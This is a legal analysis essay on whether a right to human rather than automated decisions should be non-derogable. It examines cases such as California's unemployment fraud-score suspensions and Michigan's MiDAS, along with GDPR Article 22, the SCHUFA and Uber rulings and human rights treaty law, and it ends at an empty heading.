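# A non-derogable right to human judgment: whether cost or emergency can justify automated decisions

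## What the guarantee would promise and the legal terms it depends on

A right to a human decision entitles people to have a person, rather than a machine, decide matters that affect their legal position. The term can mean a ban on leaving certain decisions to software, a right to opt out of automation, or a right to have a person review the software's output. Data protection law already includes versions of this right with exceptions, the best known being Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Some reformers want a stronger version that ranks among the basic human rights and makes no exception for cost or emergency.

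The guarantee is meant to prevent cases like one in California. In December 2020 the state's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, hired a contractor to check nearly 10 million pandemic claims and give each a "fraud score". According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), a brief by the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal advisers, the department then stopped payment on 1.1 million claims without warning. At least 600,000 of those claims were genuine. (An early count by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) put the suspensions at 1.4 million.) ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts* reported that many people lost access to their accounts on New Year's Eve. So many claimants then tried to prove their identity again that payments were delayed further. Eligible workers went weeks without money,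 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) told legislators.

The 2022 brief mentions no official who read the flagged files before the payments stopped, and officials probably could not have read them all. At the start of the pandemic the department's staff could process about 2,000 claims a day by hand, and at that pace 1.1 million files would take 550 days.

*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes MiDAS, a system Michigan used to accuse more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. When the system found a discrepancy in someone's record, it posted a questionnaire to their online account, which many people no longer had reason to check. If they didn't reply within ten days, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software entered a finding of fraud. Their right to benefits ended immediately and penalties began. A federal appeals court wrote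 in 2019 that "no human being took part in this process", though it drew part of its account from the claimants' complaint. A review of more than 22,000 of the findings concluded that 93 percent involved no fraud. In 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud determinations.

### The guarantee in its strongest form

The strictest version of the guarantee comes from Redemocratize, a civic project that drafts principles for future democratic constitutions. Its publications are not law. *Envisioning Resilient Democracy* describes the project as neither a campaign nor a policy platform, and invites anyone to revise its principles.

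Redemocratize's *Human Primacy* holds that no machine may deny a person a right, a benefit or their liberty. The project calls human judgment over such decisions a "non-derogable guarantee" and a "floor right", meaning a minimum that no government may go below. Under this principle, "no efficiency gain, no budget constraint, and no emergency" can justify handing these decisions to automated systems. The principle covers welfare, bail and sentencing, asylum, medical coverage, hiring and firing, school placement and the targeting of police surveillance.

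Redemocratize would let people use software to inform a decision but not delegate the decision to it. For example, a judge may use a program to understand sentencing patterns but may not let it set the sentence. The person who decides must also have the authority, information and time to exercise independent judgment. Lawyers would call this meaningful human involvement, meaning that someone competent considers the case and can reach a different result. A decision that takes effect without such involvement is solely automated, even if a clerk clicked a button in the process.

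The same tool can assist a human decision or replace it, depending on how it is used. Michigan's food-aid officials now use an AI tool to pick out the cases "most likely for fraud", as one official said in Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The tool is assisting if a caseworker then reads the file with an open mind. The Big Issue reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend payment automatically on every account its fraud detector marked as suspicious, though a senior official told MPs it had dropped the practice. Those suspensions were automated decisions. A suspension is formally provisional, but Stevens (2022), in *Risky business*, quotes an MP whose constituents had lost their payments on suspicion of fraud, in the worst case for 11 months.

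Redemocratize leaves unclear whether machines could approve benefits without human judgment, which would make a large practical difference. The specific acts it forbids machines to perform nearly all impose losses, such as curtailing rights, denying benefits or restricting liberty. Yet its general rule requires human judgment in every decision affecting fundamental rights and entitlements, and a decision to pay someone surely affects their entitlements. Read broadly, the rule would have stopped California's computers from approving straightforward claims, which is how the department paid many people quickly while it sent about 40 percent of applications to staff. A narrower reading would let machines approve claims but require a person to deny them. That looks more sensible for benefits, where a fast and correct approval hurts nobody. It works less well for jobs or school places, where accepting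 one applicant means rejecting another.

### Whom human rights treaties bind

In human rights law, such a guarantee would mostly be set out in treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. Most states, if not all, have ratified at least one human rights treaty, according to Geneva Academy's *The Universality of Human Rights*. A state owes the rights to people under its authority, whether or not they are citizens. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on civil liberties, extends them to "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", as quoted by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. Public agencies count as the state for this purpose, so when an agency stops a benefit, the state has stopped it, even if the agency relied on a contractor's score.

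The guarantee would be harder to enforce against companies. The international lawyer Yuval Shany explains in *From digital rights to international human rights* that a state must protect individuals from infringements by other people and by companies, including technology companies. So if an insurer's algorithm refuses to pay for an operation, the patient's complaint under the treaty would be against the state, for failing to regulate the insurer. The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are not binding, and Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, describes efforts to conclude a binding treaty as so far futile. Much of Redemocratize's list (insurers, employers, private schools) would therefore depend on national legislation even if every state accepted the guarantee.

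### Limitation and derogation

Most human rights can give way to something. Treaties provide two devices for this, and the guarantee's wording refers to only one of them.

A limitation is a restriction that the treaty permits in ordinary times. Shany lists the three parts of the usual test as legality, a legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. For example, a statute may allow the police to tap a suspect's phone if a judge issues a warrant. The statute satisfies legality because people can find out in advance what the police may do. Investigating serious crime is a legitimate aim. The tap is necessary if no milder method would have worked, and proportionate if the intrusion is not too great for what it achieves. If the tap passes the whole test, the state has limited the right to privacy without violating or suspending it. Shany adds that proportionality should often require a substitute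 safeguard. A state that lets developers train systems on personal data, for instance, may have to require them to anonymise it.

This test can be hard to pass. If Californians had held a right to a human decision that could be limited, the department might have had to defend its mass suspension in court. Preventing fraud would easily have qualified as an aim, since the administration suspected $18.7 billion of it in the federal pandemic programme for self-employed workers alone. Necessity would have been much harder to show, because the department could have asked people to verify their identity before it stopped their payments. It took a similar approach to another problem in July 2021, when it began paying claimants who were waiting for an eligibility interview instead of withholding the money until the interview.

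A derogation is a temporary departure from a treaty obligation during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the state must officially proclaim the emergency, go no further than the situation strictly requires, and tell the other parties which provisions it is departing from and why. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the United Kingdom derogated from the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. A declaration of emergency under domestic law, such as the one California's governor made in March 2020, is not a derogation. Only the national government can derogate, and it does so under the treaty.

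The treaties list certain rights as non-derogable, which means that a state may not suspend them even in such an emergency. A state may still restrict some of them. Freedom of religion is non-derogable under the Covenant, but the treaty lets a state limit religious practice to protect public safety, so a fire officer may close an overcrowded temple even when there is no public emergency. A right that can never be limited, such as freedom from torture, is called absolute. A right can have one of these properties without the other.

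### Four claims in one guarantee

Redemocratize's guarantee contains four claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest:

- A human being must make the decision.
- Ordinary cost savings do not excuse a state from providing one.
- A shortage of money does not excuse it either.
- Nor does an emergency.

A government that automates decisions to save money is in a different position from one that lacks trained staff. Michigan had staff who could read files, but it laid off a third of its unemployment agency's workers, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit, when it adopted MiDAS. In 2020, California was short of trained staff regardless of how much it was willing to spend. New claims rose from about 40,000 a week to an average of 500,000, and by September the backlog was 1.7 million.

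Redemocratize argues that a government that justifies automation by pleading a shortage of officials has already chosen to underfund human decision-making. That describes Michigan well but California only in part, because no legislature could have trained enough caseworkers in two months. Still, California's department had made its own shortage worse by wasting much of the labour it needed. A review team appointed by the governor found that the department's staff uncovered only one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer scrutiny.

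The law also distinguishes between wanting to save money and lacking it. A ministry that automates to save money would defend itself under the three-part test, arguing that cheap and prompt administration is a legitimate aim. A ministry that cannot afford enough officials would more likely invoke progressive realisation, the principle in treaties on economic and social rights that a state may fulfil some duties step by step as its resources permit. To rule out that argument, a drafter would have to specify that the duty to provide a human decision-maker applies in full from the first day.

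Making the right non-derogable would prevent governments from suspending it in an emergency, but not from limiting it to save money or time. A ministry that replaces its caseworkers with software when there is no emergency has suspended nothing, so a claimant could not use a ban on derogation to challenge the change. Ruling out efficiency as a justification requires a further rule against limitation. The drafter could make the right absolute, or could exclude cost and speed as legitimate aims while still allowing limits on other grounds, such as protecting someone else's rights. The drafter could also rule out cost as a justification in normal times but allow the right to be suspended in a declared emergency. The right would then be derogable, but in one respect stricter than many non-derogable rights.

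Making the right non-derogable protects it less than it seems to, even in an emergency. If the right is open to limitation, a government facing an epidemic or a surge of claims need not derogate from it. The government can argue that automation serves a legitimate aim, such as public health or the prompt payment of benefits, and is proportionate while the crisis lasts. A court might well reject that argument, but it would do so by applying the three-part test, and the ban on derogation would be irrelevant.

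Redemocratize uses "non-derogable" more broadly than treaty lawyers do. Its *Universal Human Rights* defines a non-derogable floor as one that no emergency declaration, statute, executive order or popular vote may suspend. This definition combines protection against emergencies with constitutional entrenchment, which protects against later majorities. It does not address ordinary limitation, because a government that limits a right will deny that it has suspended it. The project fills this gap for efficiency and budgets by explicitly rejecting them as justifications, but its position on other grounds, such as a claimant's preference for an automated decision, is unclear.

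The project's reason for such strictness is that a right which a state can suspend in difficult times "was never a right at all". But the Covenant allows states to derogate from the right to liberty and from freedom of assembly, and few people would conclude that these were never rights. A case for making the right to human judgment non-derogable has to show why it belongs with the prohibition of torture rather than with those two rights.

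Shany, by contrast, thinks a right to a human decision should be relative, meaning that it can be restricted under the three-part test. Scale, cost and efficiency could then count in favour of automation where people can reasonably expect it, as with tax rates and parking tickets, though much might depend on whether those people can appeal effectively.

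## Rights to a human decision in current law and their exceptions

Most existing laws that give people a right to a human decision allow other interests to override it, as Shany recommends. These laws differ in how strong the right is to begin with and in what can override it.

### Exclusion, opt-out and review

The three forms of the right differ in when a person becomes involved. An exclusion of machines requires a person to decide every case, whether or not anyone complains, as Michigan's 2017 law does for findings of fraud. An opt-out lets software decide unless someone objects beforehand, and a right of review applies only after the software has decided.

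Under an exclusion, the agency has to staff every case, while an opt-out or a right of review needs staff only for the people who use it. Both are therefore much cheaper than an exclusion, but neither helps people who don't know about it. Research by the Dutch data protection authority, reported by the trade news site PPC Land, found that nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention. Many of the people Michigan accused of fraud probably didn't know that the decisions were automated, so they could not have objected.

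A right to have an automated decision reviewed does not always include a right to a human reviewer. Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement, Congress voted in 2019 to restore it, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the restoration, partly because of the burden on start-ups. Brazilians can still ask a company to review an automated decision, but the company may use another program to do so.

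### From personality profiles to the GDPR

The right began in France with the data protection act of 6 January 1978, which restricted the use of automated personality profiles in decisions that assessed a person's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on a profile, even in part. Government agencies and companies could use a profile, provided it was not the only basis for the decision. The act listed no exceptions to either rule, but both covered only assessments of behaviour, so a program that calculated a pension from a birth date and a record of contributions fell outside them.

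The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to all member states. Article 15 gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their performance at work, creditworthiness or conduct. It also introduced exceptions. A national law could authorise such decisions if it included safeguards. A company could automate decisions about entering into or carrying out a contract if it either offered safeguards or gave the person what they had asked for.

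So a bank's computer could grant a loan by itself, but a refusal required some further protection. This resembles the narrower reading of Redemocratize's principle, under which machines may approve but not deny. German insurance law still has such a rule, which lets an insurer's software decide a claim alone if it grants what the customer asked for.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 covers automated decisions whether or not they evaluate someone's personality. The regulation added consent as an exception. It also gave many people affected by the exceptions a right to human intervention, whereas the directive had mentioned only a chance to put their point of view.

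Since 2018, France has allowed government agencies to make fully automated decisions about individuals if they use no sensitive data and can explain in detail how the algorithm treated the person. Agencies may not fully automate decisions on administrative appeals. The Constitutional Council upheld the change but barred agencies from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval. For most public decisions, France has thus replaced its ban on full automation with a right to human review, though it kept the ban for courts.

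### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 prohibits certain automated decisions in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). Lawyers had disagreed for years about whether people had to invoke the article, since a right "not to be subject to" such decisions sounds like an opt-out.

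The prohibition applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

Legal effects are the easiest to recognise. A ministry that stops a benefit or refuses someone entry to the country changes their legal position. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement as examples of similarly significant effects. The effect need not be bad. An automatic grant of a benefit also changes someone's legal position, so on a literal reading an agency needs an exception even to let a computer approve claims.

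"Solely" is harder to apply. Guidelines that the European data protection regulators adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The Dutch authority took a similar position in a draft it released for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft required assessors to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to do so when warranted.

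The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR still leaves a large gap. If a loan officer reads every file but follows the computer's score 99 times out of 100, a person has arguably taken each decision, and the prohibition does not apply to the bank. The SCHUFA judgment narrowed this gap by treating the production of the score as an automated decision in itself when the lender relies heavily on it.

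SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the company to disclose the data behind the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

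The Court of Justice disagreed and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that any other reading would have left OQ without recourse. The lender could have said that its loan officer made the decision, SCHUFA could have said that the lender made it, and the lender would not have known how the score worked. The Court left the German judges to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

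The judgment does not specify how strongly a decision must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. It matters well beyond credit because governments buy scores too. If California's unemployment agency had been subject to the GDPR, its contractor's fraud scores might themselves have counted as decisions, because the agency stopped payments based on them. This would extend the Court's reasoning from contracts to benefits, but I see no obvious reason why the extension would fail.

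Regulators and courts have since enforced Article 22 more actively. PPC Land lists a September 2025 Austrian ruling against automated credit scores and an August 2026 Berlin judgment against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

### The exceptions in Articles 22 and 23

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has given explicit consent, or if a law authorises it.

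An automated decision must be more than convenient to count as necessary, but a large number of cases can meet that test. The regulators' 2018 guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. Automated shortlisting may be necessary if the employer cannot practically find suitable candidates without first sifting the applications by machine. Article 22 therefore already allows some room for efficiency, at least where working without automation is close to impossible.

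Government agencies can seldom use consent to justify automated decisions, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and someone who needs a benefit can hardly refuse the agency that pays it. Agencies mostly rely on laws that authorise such decisions. German tax offices, for example, may issue assessments entirely by computer unless something about the case calls for an official. Other German agencies may fully automate a decision if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law might authorise automated decisions.

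An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Only these two of the three exceptions expressly require this, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Under the third, the law authorising the decision must contain "suitable measures", which Article 22 of the GDPR does not define. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention as one such measure, and the Court of Justice relied on that passage in SCHUFA, so a law that did not provide for human intervention could be challenged.

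Sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, receive more protection. An automated decision may be based on them only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

Article 23 allows member states and the EU to restrict Article 22, including the right to human intervention. They must do so through legislation that respects the essence of fundamental rights and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. These conditions are close to the three-part test for limiting human rights. The permitted aims include national security, the prosecution of crime and important economic or financial interests of the state, among them "monetary, budgetary and taxation matters, public health and social security".

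That list includes the budget as a legitimate aim, which directly conflicts with Redemocratize's guarantee. A government would still have to prove necessity and proportionality, and merely wanting to employ fewer caseworkers would probably not be enough.

### The Uber decision

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It acted on complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the official summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since stopped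 the practices.

The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, explains the legal reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority treated the deactivations as automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention". The deactivations had a significant effect because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money through the platform.

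Temporary suspensions counted under Article 22 as well as permanent ones. An organisation therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by calling a measure provisional, at least if the measure stops someone's income. California's department would have faced the same problem, since it suspended claims to investigate them.

Uber disputes the decision. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to the Greek news outlet Newsbeast (*Ολλανδία*). The company calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021.

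If the human reviews came after the suspensions, they would not have been enough by themselves, because Article 22 requires a person to decide first unless an exception applies. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, made the same point in a statement quoted by PPC Land: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Mills & Reeve draw a weaker lesson from the case, that companies should keep a human available to step in when people feel the automation is unfair. In the EU, that is enough only for a company that already qualifies for an exception.

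Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. Until one does, a large fine is not a reliable guide to the law. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR no longer stood or were being challenged.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. A company could also claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land comments that the Uber analysis "would have looked different" under this text. That seems right for the contract exception, but Uber would still have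 owed its drivers human intervention on request, so the dispute would have moved to whether the reviews Uber describes were genuine.

The proposal is not law, and the member states appear to have dropped its change to Article 22. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, reported this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which covers the member states' first compromise text from February, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

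The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarise that position. Both list amendments on AI training, research and data breaches but none to Article 22. This suggests that the Council kept the deletion, although the summaries may be incomplete.

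Parliament has yet to agree its own position, which is expected in February 2027, according to Rudl's report for the German site netzpolitik.org, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The three institutions will then negotiate, and the Commission's wording could return. Until they finish, the 2018 text of Article 22 remains in force.

### Other data protection laws

Police and prosecutors come under a separate EU law, the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them. It has no exception for consent or contract, which would make little sense for a suspect. The authorising law must at least provide a right to human intervention, so the directive is more explicit on this point than the GDPR's Article 22.

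Convention 108+ is the modernised data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Article 9 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It doesn't expressly require a human to consider those views, though it is hard to see how software could properly consider an unexpected objection. A law can authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards. Another clause allows exceptions for purposes including national security and the state's important economic and financial interests. Under its current rules, the modernised convention needs 38 ratifications to take effect, and it had not reached that number by mid-2025.

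The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company can now automate a significant decision if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, whereas EU law requires contractual necessity, consent or legal authorisation. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For most decisions, UK law therefore now offers human review instead of restricting automation. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, but it lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

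The act's rules for British police better show how the law treats emergencies. A force can withhold the safeguards where necessary to protect national security, for instance, or to avoid obstructing an investigation, but it must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. This resembles an interim automated measure, a provisional machine decision that a human decision must follow within a fixed time, except that the act sets no fixed time.

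Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives people the right to demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests. They can also refuse to let an organisation decide by automated means alone, and the article lists no exceptions to this right of refusal.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare when technology wholly or substantially replaces human decision-making. Consumers can opt out unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Certain uses in hiring, admissions and the allocation of work are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if the technology works for its purpose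 and does not unlawfully discriminate.

California's rules define human involvement unusually well. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. But the rules apply only to businesses, so they would not have covered the state's suspension of unemployment benefits in 2020.

### Oversight duties in AI law

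Laws on artificial intelligence tend to regulate the system instead of giving the person a right. The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for benefits, hiring, policing and asylum, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

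These duties do not require the overseer to consider each case. An official who monitors a system that handles thousands of claims a day could fulfil them without reading most of the files, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit the resulting decisions. For remote biometric identification, the act does require two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, border and asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

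The act also entitles people to an explanation of significant adverse decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. EU or national law can restrict this right too. An explanation may help someone challenge a decision, but the right to one does not require a human to make the decision again.

Much of this does not apply yet. According to Digital Policy Alert, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Under the agreed text described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, those duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This amendment is separate from the stalled proposal on Article 22, though both are called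 the Digital Omnibus.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Press accounts conflict about its current status, so citing it as binding law is unsafe without checking the treaty office's register.

The convention obliges states to provide effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights, but existing international and domestic law determines what those safeguards are. Its explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example. The convention does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

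| Instrument | Form of the right | When a machine may decide alone | Access to a human being |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Exclusion | Contract, explicit consent or authorising law; Article 23 allows further restrictions | On request; express for contract and consent |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Exclusion | Authorising law | On request |
| Convention 108+, Article 9 | Right to have one's views considered | Authorising law, or exceptions for listed public interests | Not express |
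| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Mostly review | Most lawful grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data | On request; police may postpone it |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Opt-out | Until the person refuses | After refusal |
| California's 2027 rules | Opt-out or review | If the person does not opt out, or an exemption applies | By opting out, or on appeal where the business offers one |
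| EU AI Act | None; a duty of oversight | The act contains no general prohibition | An overseer who can override the system |
| Council of Europe AI convention | None; a duty to provide safeguards | The convention contains no general prohibition | Depends on other law |

### Rules with no listed exception

A few narrower rules come closer to the guarantee that Redemocratize proposes. One is a French rule for courts that has remained through every revision of the 1978 act. It forbids judges to base a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing designed to evaluate their personality, and the act makes no exception for crowded courts or emergencies. The rule is stricter in one respect than Redemocratize, which lets judges consult software.

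The EU's 2016 directive on airline passenger records also requires human judgment. Governments search these records for possible terrorists and serious criminals, using software that compares passengers with databases and risk criteria. An official must individually review every match, and authorities may not take a decision that harms or significantly affects a passenger based only on the automated result. The directive provides no exception, although terrorism is one of the strongest reasons a government can give for acting quickly. Review is needed because the software is often wrong. According to figures the Court of Justice cited in 2022, officials who checked the matches by hand in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people the software flagged had been flagged wrongly.

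China's right of refusal also has no listed exception, but that gives limited protection. The Chinese legislature could authorise an agency to decide by machine in a later statute, the French parliament could repeal the rule for courts by an ordinary vote, and the EU's legislators could amend the passenger directive. None of these texts has the constitutional entrenchment that Redemocratize includes in its idea of a non-derogable floor. Legislators made room for urgency even in the AI Act, a law meant to protect people, by letting police begin live facial recognition in an urgent case before they have authorisation.

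None of the instruments compared here provides a general right to a human decision that is immune from exceptions. The strict rules cover only a small class of decisions, and legislatures can override the broad ones for reasons that often include public money. If such a right already exists, it must come from a constitution or a human rights treaty.

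## Whether existing human rights treaties already require a human decision-maker

Neither the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights nor the European Convention on Human Rights mentions automated decisions. The treaties date from 1966 and 1950, when only a person could decide a court case or an asylum claim, so a right to a human decision-maker would have to be implicit in guarantees written for other purposes. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the Convention, could find such a right there. But by January 2026 it had "yet to directly address AI", according to the Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government officials.

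Several treaty guarantees entitle a person to individual consideration, meaning that the state must look at the facts of that person's case before it acts. A treaty that requires only this might permit a program to decide, since a program that took account of everything in a file, including whatever the applicant wrote, would arguably have considered the applicant. An official who stamped 500 identical refusals without opening the files would not meet that requirement, even though a human made the decisions.

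### Fair trial

Article 14 of the Covenant entitles anyone who faces a criminal charge or is party to a civil suit to a hearing by "a competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 6 of the European Convention is nearly identical. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors compliance with the Covenant, said in 2007 that the right to such a tribunal is absolute. If a tribunal must consist of people, no state could replace its judges with software to save money, and Redemocratize's guarantee would already exist for courts.

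Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, told the General Assembly in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025) that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". She applies this to small claims too, because a litigant may depend heavily on a small sum. A special rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, and her reports do not bind states or courts.

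Satterthwaite's legal argument is short. She defines independence as freedom from outside pressure and impartiality as freedom from bias, then states her view about human judges without deriving it from either. Neither quality obviously requires a human. The judges she consulted gave her further reasons. Some thought that only a human verdict could respect a criminal defendant's dignity, and others said that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision. The second argument has the strongest legal basis, since a fair trial normally requires the court to explain its judgment. But it depends on a claim about technology that may not stay true. Programs can already write fluent legal reasons, though it is much less clear that those reasons explain how the program reached its result.

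She also leaves some room for automation. She reports that some states have begun to use or consider automated decisions, supervised by a human judge, in high-volume cases such as air passengers' complaints. In Brazil, where more than 80 million cases await judgment, she says many people think a tool that speeds up adjudication is worth its risks. Such automation is hard to reconcile with an absolute right unless the supervising judge really decides each case.

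Sir Geoffrey Vos doubts that the treaties go as far as Satterthwaite believes. He gave the lecture *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (Vos, 2024) as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, and in it offered two reasons why Article 6 may not cover the point. The first is that it may one day be possible to show that AI decisions are fair and impartial. The second is that if a human judge makes the decision with advice from AI, it is hard to say that the tribunal is not independent and impartial.

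Vos predicts that AI may prove impartial, which is one of the qualities Article 6 requires of a tribunal. Satterthwaite would have a better argument from the word "tribunal" itself. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), the European Court held that the very notion of a tribunal implies judges chosen on merit, who have "technical competence and moral integrity". Software may well be competent, but it could not literally have moral integrity. The case, however, concerned the appointment of human judges. Iceland's justice minister had passed over four of the candidates whom an expert committee ranked highest for a new appeal court, and the Court had to decide whether a judge she appointed instead belonged to a lawful tribunal. A later court could therefore treat the passage as a rule only for choosing among human candidates.

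*Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") sides with Satterthwaite, arguing that Article 6 and Article 14 implicitly require human adjudication and citing qualities such as reasoned judgment and empathy. It also argues that the requirement should be made explicit, which would be less urgent if courts already recognised it.

Vos's point about AI advice is harder to answer, because a judge who signs whatever a program drafts is still a human judge. Satterthwaite replies that the judge may not be an independent one. If a program leaves evidence out of its summary, the judge may disregard that evidence, and she concludes that keeping a human in the process will often not be enough to ensure an independent decision. This is a plausible extension of the rule against improper influence. But judges have long relied on clerks to summarise evidence and draft judgments,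 and nobody thinks that this alone makes a trial unfair. A litigant would have to show why relying on a program is worse than relying on a clerk.

The treaties' rules on arrest give firmer textual support for requiring a human decision-maker. Article 9 of the Covenant and Article 5 of the European Convention require the police to bring a person detained on a criminal charge promptly before "a judge or other officer authorised by law to exercise judicial power". In *Schiesser v Switzerland* (1979), the European Court held that this officer must personally hear the detainee. A computer program is not an officer in the ordinary sense of the word, and it cannot hear anyone personally. A state that let software alone decide whether to hold a suspect after arrest would therefore probably violate both treaties. But the rule covers only that first appearance, and it does not stop the judge from consulting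 a risk score.

Even if every tribunal must be human, Article 6 would not cover most of the decisions on Redemocratize's list. It applies only to criminal charges and disputes over "civil rights and obligations". The European Court counts most disputes over social security benefits as civil, but in *Maaouia v France* (2000) it excluded decisions on the entry, stay and deportation of foreigners, so asylum claims are excluded too.

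Article 6 also lets officials make the first decision in many cases. An agency need not be an independent tribunal if the person affected can appeal its decision to an independent court. The European Court accepted this for minor traffic offences in *Öztürk v Germany* (1984). Even on the most generous reading, Article 6 gives a benefit claimant a human judge only on appeal. If Article 6 had applied in Michigan, the state could probably have let MiDAS make its findings of fraud as long as people could appeal to a judge. An appeal would have helped only those who learned of the finding in time.

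The appeal must at least be able to correct the agency's mistakes. In *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), a London council refused to backdate a woman's housing benefit because it did not accept her explanation for applying late. The board that heard her appeal included councillors from the same council, and the High Court could not rehear the evidence on whether she was telling the truth. The European Court found a violation of Article 6. By the same reasoning, a state could not use a program to decide that someone committed fraud and then limit the judge to checking that the program ran correctly.

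### Respect for private life

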